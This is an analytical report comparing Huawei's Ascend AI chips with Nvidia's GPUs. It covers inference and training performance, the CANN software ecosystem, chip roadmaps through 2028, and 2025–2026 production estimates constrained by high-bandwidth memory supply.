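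Ascend could serve a leading model, but that does not show how its speed compared with Nvidia's. In June, Shan and colleagues promised to compare Huawei's chips with the H200 and B200 on the same benchmark. The July edition of SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* covered chips from Nvidia and AMD but none from Huawei. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that DeepSeek warned supply would limit V4's throughput until large 950PR systems shipped in volume in the second half of the year.

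The Chinese AI company MiniMax released its M4 model in December 2026. 中国宁波网's *全新模型发布 国产大模型迎来新突破* (2026), a Xinhua report carried by a Ningbo news site, gives M4's decode throughput as 1,589 tokens per second on each Ascend 950DT, with every user receiving 100 tokens per second. Downing (2026), in *Huawei’s Ascend 950DT reportedly matches Nvidia GB300 decode speeds on MiniMax M4*, describes this as level with rival models on Nvidia's GB300, while the Xinhua report puts it at three times the throughput of Kimi-K3.1, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a GB300.

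Both comparisons run different models on the two chips. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters but uses only 66 billion per token. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1, uses 104 billion, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026). M4 also needs unusually little fast memory for its attention cache, the stored data that lets a model refer back to earlier tokens. The cache takes about a quarter of the space per token that the previous version's did, and TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) reports that much of it sits on solid-state drives instead of in HBM.

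The hardware figures suggest that these design choices account for most of the result. According to the Xinhua report, the 950DT has 13% of the GB300's compute, so three times the throughput would mean 23 times as many tokens per unit of peak compute. The 950DT also has about half the memory bandwidth, so its advantage per unit of bandwidth would be sixfold. No plausible difference between the chips could produce gains that large. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, credits the redesign of M4 and the system around it with a 55-fold gain in efficiency over two months.

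Cunningham's estimates, which compare the chips on the same models, favor Nvidia. Cunningham calculates that a GB300 would deliver 2.9 to 3.3 times the inference throughput of a 950DT on DeepSeek's V4 models and LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. These figures are calculated from the hardware rather than measured, but they are close to the ratio of four Huawei chips to one Nvidia chip that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly gave investors in July 2026. Cunningham also estimates that the GB300 and 950DT use about the same energy per token, while the 910C uses roughly three times as much as the 950DT.

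Running M4 on both chips would be a fairer test. MiniMax plans to release the model's weights after safety evaluations, which would let outsiders run that test.

### Training on Ascend

Training is harder for Huawei than inference. Inference can run on many separate groups of chips, but a training run has to synchronize the whole cluster, so one slow or broken machine can delay thousands of others. Training also depends more on compute, where Nvidia's lead is larger than in memory bandwidth.

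The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its planned R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference. The failure is consistent with a warning in Tom's Hardware that long-term reliability in training was a critical weakness of Chinese processors.

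Huawei has nevertheless trained a model of similar size. Its Pangu Ultra MoE has 718 billion parameters and uses 39 billion of them per token. Huawei reports about 30% utilisation on a cluster of roughly 6,000 Ascend chips. This is compatible with DeepSeek's difficulties, because Huawei's engineers could design Pangu around their own chips and fix the software as they went, while DeepSeek had to move methods it had developed on Nvidia hardware. Huawei's result therefore shows what a well-tuned run can achieve, though an outside laboratory found that hard to match in 2025.

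The 30% figure also leaves out time lost to failures and restarts. Cunningham assumes a large Ascend cluster makes progress for 40 to 75% of elapsed time. Multiplying that range by 30% gives 12 to 23% of the cluster's theoretical peak over a whole run. Huawei says it has cut daily training failures by 70%, but it has not said how many there were before.

Meituan provides evidence from outside Huawei. The company says it trained LongCat 2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators without having to return to an earlier saved version. It did not name the chip but said each had less memory than an H800's 80 GB. That rules out the 910C and fits the 64 GB 910B, though another Chinese chip is possible.

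Cunningham estimates the computation in the run from the 48 billion parameters that LongCat uses per token and the 35 trillion tokens in its training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or about 10²⁵ in total. A 910B at 30% utilisation performs about 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the job needs roughly a million productive chip-days. Allowing for lost time, Cunningham estimates 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. The run shows that training at this scale is feasible on Chinese chips, but its efficiency is unknown because Meituan has not disclosed the actual duration, utilisation or failure rate.

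Cunningham estimates that a GB300 delivers 8 to 10 times the training throughput of a 910C or 950DT. The GB300 has about five times the raw compute of the 950DT, so the estimate implies that the share of peak compute Huawei's clusters turn into useful training is 50 to 63% of Nvidia's share. Nobody has measured this difference in matched training runs.

DeepSeek used Ascend chips for V4, but it is unclear whether it has overcome its earlier difficulties with them. Cunningham notes that Reuters reported some training of V4 on Huawei chips, but that Huawei's statement did not specify the stage. Much of the work after initial training consists of generating and scoring answers, which resembles inference and suits Ascend better. Cunningham finds it plausible that DeepSeek's reported 16,000 Huawei chips handle this work as well as users' requests, but sees no proof that they were used for V4's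 initial training. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

### CANN and CUDA

Programs use Nvidia's GPUs through CUDA, a software platform that the company and outside developers have built over two decades. Huawei's equivalent is CANN, the Compute Architecture for Neural Networks, which it began to open-source in August 2025. Both include kernels, small programs that carry out individual operations such as multiplying matrices. A poorly written kernel can leave most of a chip idle. Shan and colleagues reported that better kernels and a switch to FP4 raised V4's throughput on AMD's MI355X more than 100-fold in under a month.

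How hard it is to move a model to Ascend depends on how its developers wrote it. Code in PyTorch, a widely used framework for AI programs, can run on Ascend as well as Nvidia chips if CANN supports the operations it calls. DeepSeek and other leading laboratories also write their own kernels for speed, and those depend on the details of the chip. An Ascend chip has separate matrix and vector cores that can each run their own code, so programmers have to divide the work differently than on an Nvidia GPU.

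CANN's main weakness is that fewer people outside Huawei write and tune software for it. When DeepSeek released V4, the open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang ran it on Nvidia hardware immediately. Huawei also had its software ready by launch day, but only after working closely with DeepSeek. Shan and colleagues describe Huawei's strategy as supplying the kernels, the converted model and instructions for running it when an important Chinese model comes out. That works well for a few prominent models, but a smaller laboratory with an unusual design cannot count on the same help.

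Huawei is trying to make its chips work with the tools developers already use. At MiniMax's event in December, Huawei engineer Hu Ting said Huawei had contributed a plug-in mechanism to vLLM, according to Chi and Xu.

On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend support for six software projects. Five are its own, including DeepGEMM for matrix multiplication, DeepEP for sending tokens between experts and FlashMLA for attention. The sixth is TileLang, an open-source language for writing kernels that was developed outside the company. Other developers can now build on code DeepSeek wrote for its own models instead of starting from Huawei's lower-level tools. TileLang may matter most in the long run, because developers can use it for both Huawei's and Nvidia's chips, even if they still have to tune the code for each.

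Shan and Patel see the release as part of an exchange between DeepSeek, which cannot buy all the computing power it needs, and Huawei, which has no leading AI laboratory of its own to prove its chips. They already consider Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027. The release makes that more likely, but it helps most with models that resemble DeepSeek's. Developers of other designs will still have to write and tune their own kernels for the parts that differ.

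## Roadmaps and production estimates

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips Nvidia makes in 2026 will have about 25 times the combined computing power of those Huawei makes, the largest gap in the published comparisons. It multiplied the number of chips it expects each company to produce by their peak performance. The chip counts are uncertain because outsiders have to infer Huawei's production, and performance per chip changes as new generations arrive.

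### TPP and H100-equivalents

The 910C has a total processing performance (TPP, or peak TFLOPS times bit length) of about 12,000, compared with the H100's 15,800. Epoch AI measures a chip's peak computing power in H100-equivalents by dividing its dense FP8 peak by the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS, or by comparing 16-bit peaks if the chip has no FP8 mode. A 910C therefore counts as roughly 0.8 H100s. The Ascend 950, Huawei's main new chip of 2026, reaches 1,000 TFLOPS at FP8 and counts as 0.5 H100s.

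TPP stays the same across formats only if a chip's speed doubles each time the bit length halves. Nvidia's B300, an upgraded Blackwell GPU, triples its speed from 4.5 PFLOPS at FP8 to 13.5 PFLOPS at FP4. It is 4.5 times as fast as the Ascend 950 at FP8 and 6.75 times as fast at FP4.

### Why the Ascend 950 has less compute than the 910C

The Ascend 950 has a TPP of 8,000, a third less than the 910C. McGuire sees this as a possible sign that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is struggling to make powerful AI chips in volume. He suspects Taiwan's TSMC made most or all of the earlier 910B and 910C chips.

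Epoch AI points to the 950's smaller compute dies, two of about 400 square millimetres each, compared with 665 for each of the 910C's. Smaller dies improve yield, the share of dies that work, because each is less likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's illustration, a process that produces 70% working dies at 137 square millimetres would produce only 12% at 800.

The same formula gives a yield of 18% for a die the size of the 910C's and 35% for one the size of the 950's. Ignoring waste at the edges, a wafer would hold about 19 good dies of the larger size or 62 of the smaller, so the smaller design would provide twice as much working silicon. SMIC's real yields are unknown, and Huawei can still sell dies with a few faulty cores. Even so, the calculation shows why Huawei might accept a weaker chip now that it can no longer get dies from TSMC.

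The 950 is a third slower than the 910C at 8 bits but a third faster at 4 bits, because it has an FP4 mode. TPP does not capture this advantage. Huawei also gave the 950 hardware support for SIMT, the programming model CUDA is built on.

Huawei packages the 950's compute dies with one of two kinds of memory. The 950PR, for prefill and recommendation systems, has 128 GB at 1.6 TB/s, while the 950DT, for decode and training, has 144 GB at 4 TB/s. Huawei says it made two versions because these workloads have different needs.

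Supply probably mattered too. Huawei calls both memories HBM, but Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the compute dies for HBM. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, was making plenty of LPDDR in early 2026 but little HBM. Slow memory affects prefill least, so using LPDDR in the 950PR would save scarce HBM for the 950DT.

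### The 2025 and 2026 roadmaps

In September 2025, Huawei published a chip roadmap through 2028. According to Fortune (2025), it schedules the Ascend 950PR for the first quarter of 2026, the 950DT for the end of 2026, the 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027, and the 970 for the fourth quarter of 2028.

A year later, Huawei split the 960 into two chips and moved up both schedules. 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) reports that the 960DT will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter early. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026) lists the new specifications. The table gives peak dense performance in PFLOPS.

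| Chip | Timing | FP8 | FP4 | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Q1 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960, 2025 roadmap | Q4 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960DT, 2026 roadmap | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR, 2026 roadmap | Q3 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970, 2025 roadmap | Q4 2028 | 4 | 8 | 288 | 14.4 |
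| Ascend 970, 2026 roadmap | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 | 14.4 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | Shipping | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | H2 2026 | about 17 | 35 | 288 | 22 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra (Epoch AI's assumptions) | 2028 | not given | 38 | 256 | 31 |

Epoch AI uses 35 PFLOPS for Rubin at FP4, although Nvidia's system total of 3.6 EFLOPS works out to 50 PFLOPS per GPU. Epoch AI's Rubin Ultra figures are more speculative because Nvidia is reportedly considering as little as 192 GB of memory per chip instead of the 1 TB in early reports.

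Apart from the earlier dates, Huawei's new roadmap mainly improves FP4. The 960PR has twice the FP4 peak of the original 960 but the same FP8 peak. The new 970 gains 75% at FP4 and loses 10% at FP8. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Epoch AI's summary of its report, Somala and Bye (2026) attribute part of the improvement to an architecture that performs more low-precision calculations with the same silicon. They put Huawei's target at a sevenfold gain over two generations, which matches the rise from 2 to 14 PFLOPS at FP4. The corresponding FP8 gain is 3.6-fold.

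Huawei cannot get most of this from denser transistors. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, against about 224 million for the TSMC process Nvidia uses for Rubin. The 970 will probably use SMIC's next process, which adds only about 20%. Huawei therefore has to use larger dies or put more of them in each package, which raises costs and the risk of defects. It also plans to stack logic dies, but not in an Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to do so in 2028.

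### How far behind each chip is

In December 2025, McGuire estimated that the best US chips had about five times the TPP of Huawei's and would have 17 times as much by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI put the gap at 6.75 times in September 2026, comparing the B300's 13.5 PFLOPS with the 950's 2 PFLOPS at FP4. It expected the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027.

The figure of 17.5 matches Rubin's 35 PFLOPS divided by the Ascend 950's 2 PFLOPS, so it predates the faster roadmap. If the 960DT is ready on time, Rubin's lead will fall to 8.8 times in early 2027, and the 960PR would reduce it to 4.4 times later that year. At FP8, Rubin would still have about eight times the compute of either chip. McGuire's forecast also needs updating because it relied on both companies' 2025 roadmaps, and Nvidia has since reportedly delayed its denser Rubin Ultra racks to 2028.

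Both Epoch AI reports also give the gap in years. The 950 has half the FP8 compute of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, so Somala and Bye put Huawei about four years behind. They expect a similar lag through 2030, even with the faster roadmap.

At FP8 that looks right, since the 960DT would not match the H100 until early 2027. At FP4 the new roadmap shortens the lag. Epoch AI had expected the 970 to be the first Ascend to approach Nvidia's B200, about four years after the B200 arrived in late 2024. The 960PR would come close in the third quarter of 2027, less than three years after the B200, though with under a third of the B200's memory bandwidth.

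### Performance per dollar

Huawei compares better with Nvidia per dollar than per chip. The 950DT has no authoritative price, so Epoch AI assumes $20,000, against roughly $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the B300 delivers 0.34 TFLOPS of FP4 per dollar, 3.4 times the 950DT's 0.10. Both chips deliver 0.2 GB/s of memory bandwidth per dollar.

The result depends heavily on the assumed price. The 950DT would have to cost about $5,900 to match the B300 on compute per dollar, while any price below $20,000 would give it more bandwidth per dollar. Neither calculation includes the cost of electricity, networking or adapting software.

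### Total output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, in line with a Wall Street Journal report of the company's expectations. Epoch starts its breakdown with the memory available for each type of chip. The last column is each count multiplied by the chip's H100-equivalent value, about 0.51 for the 950 and 0.79 for the 910C.

| Chip | Units | Memory supply | H100-equivalents |
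|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Non-HBM, probably Chinese | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 339,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | about 880,000 |

Nvidia's estimated 5.9 million chips amount to 23 million H100-equivalents. By this measure, Huawei's output is 3.8% of Nvidia's. Nvidia's 26-fold lead, which Epoch AI rounds to 25, comes from making 3.9 times as many chips, with an average of 6.6 times the compute each. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals that most favor Huawei, its output is only 6% of Nvidia's.

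The Ascend total could still be too high. At two compute dies per chip, 1.5 million chips need about 3 million dies. *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* (RCR Wireless, 2025), citing Bloomberg, reported that Huawei planned for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including those for 600,000 910Cs. Either Huawei raised its plans considerably or the two estimates conflict. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reported that Huawei acknowledged in September 2026 that it could not keep up with demand.

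### High-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck

SMIC can probably make enough compute dies. SemiAnalysis estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and thinks Huawei could make millions of Ascend dies with 20,000 or fewer. HBM is harder to get, because the United States restricted its export to China in December 2024 and Chinese manufacturers are only starting to make it in volume.

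Huawei's earlier production relied heavily on foreign parts. It obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers through an intermediary despite US restrictions. McGuire reports that TSMC made nearly 3 million Ascend dies under this arrangement in 2023 and 2024. A teardown of a 910C found TSMC dies and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, both South Korean companies.

Chinese companies also stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks of 16 GB each before the export controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of them, or 10.4 million. It estimates that in late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight each. Including the 20% lost in packaging, these chips used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs after the same losses. Memory smuggled in 2025 raises that figure to the 430,000 in the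 table.

The 910Bs and 910Cs in this estimate needed about 1.5 million compute dies, so TSMC's deliveries alone could have supplied them all. Huawei's 2025 output is therefore weak evidence of how many advanced chips China can make on its own. Epoch AI derives the smuggling estimate from unusually high revenue at two distributors, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls it highly speculative.

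If Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, it would produce 240,000 chips in 2026, with 0.5% of the total computing power of Nvidia's output. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so its total is nearly 200 times Huawei's. CXMT is expanding quickly, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's memory advantage to shrink to 11 times by 2028. But Epoch AI also expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte to grow to nine times as production moves to Rubin Ultra. Huawei's output would then be about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 1% of Nvidia's.

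The 1% figure excludes the 950PR because that chip does not use HBM. If its memory is also Chinese, as Epoch AI thinks likely, chips with Chinese memory of any kind would provide about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 2.2% of Nvidia's output.

Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 do not depend on the newer roadmap, but those for 2028 and 2030 assume the older one. The 960DT's earlier release may not change those later estimates much. The chip has twice the FP8 compute of the 96 GB 950DT that Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026, but it needs three times as much HBM. If HBM limits production, switching to the 960DT would reduce total FP8 compute.

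The 960PR could matter more. It has the same ratio of memory bandwidth to capacity as the 950PR, which suggests that Huawei may again use slower memory that is easier to obtain. Epoch AI had seen no sign of such chips in the older roadmap.

### Production estimates for 2025

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 production vary fourfold. McGuire calculates that 800,000 910Cs would have about 5% of the computing power Nvidia produced that year. In the table, the shares for the lower estimates are proportional to that 5% and assume every chip is a 910C.

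| Estimate | Chips in 2025 | Share of Nvidia's compute |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, for all of China | 200,000 | 1.3% |
| SemiAnalysis | 200,000–300,000 | 1.3–1.9% |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 2.5% |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 800,000 | 5% |
| Epoch AI, looking back from 2026 | 800,000 | up to 5% |

Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of Huawei's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to McGuire, SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies but would have enough HBM for only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. Epoch AI later counted far more stockpiled and smuggled memory. Epoch's total also includes some weaker 910B chips, so the corresponding share should be slightly below 5%.

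Huawei's share stays small throughout, but Nvidia's lead ranges from about 20 to 80 times. Forecasts for 2026 agree more closely. McGuire's aggressive case assumes 2 million Ascend chips and gives Huawei 4%, almost the same as Epoch AI's result with 1.5 million. McGuire also assumes higher Nvidia output, which offsets the extra Ascends.

### Could Huawei's position be stronger?

Huawei is somewhat closer to Nvidia in total memory bandwidth than in compute. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM would have 1.4% as much total bandwidth as Nvidia's chips in 2026 and 3.2% as much in 2028. Including the rest of Huawei's 2026 production raises that year's figure to between 5 and 6%. Bandwidth is a better measure than peak compute for small-batch decode, but Nvidia's total is still almost 20 times Huawei's.

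Epoch AI also considers a scenario in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as China supplies to it in 2028. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. The memory would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch AI calls the scenario implausible.

Better software and networks could raise output without more chips. 李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*, reports Huawei's claim that its interconnect increases training utilisation in clusters of 100,000 chips from 20% to 35%. If all of Huawei's AI chips gained that much and Nvidia's utilisation did not change, Huawei's effective share in 2026 would rise from 3.8% to 6.7%. Starting from 20%, higher utilisation could multiply Huawei's output by at most five. Nvidia's software also has room to improve. Epoch AI cites a test in which changing the serving program raised a GB300's throughput from 1,920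 to 9,228 tokens per second.

Huawei compares best with Nvidia within the Chinese market. Epoch AI credits it with 80% of China's domestic production of AI computing power, while Nvidia's global output includes millions of chips that Chinese companies cannot legally buy. The roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong have about as much peak compute as 600,000 H100s, which is less than Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Larger imports could quickly change that. In a scenario McGuire considered, Nvidia would sell China 3 million H200s in 2026, over three times Huawei's output.
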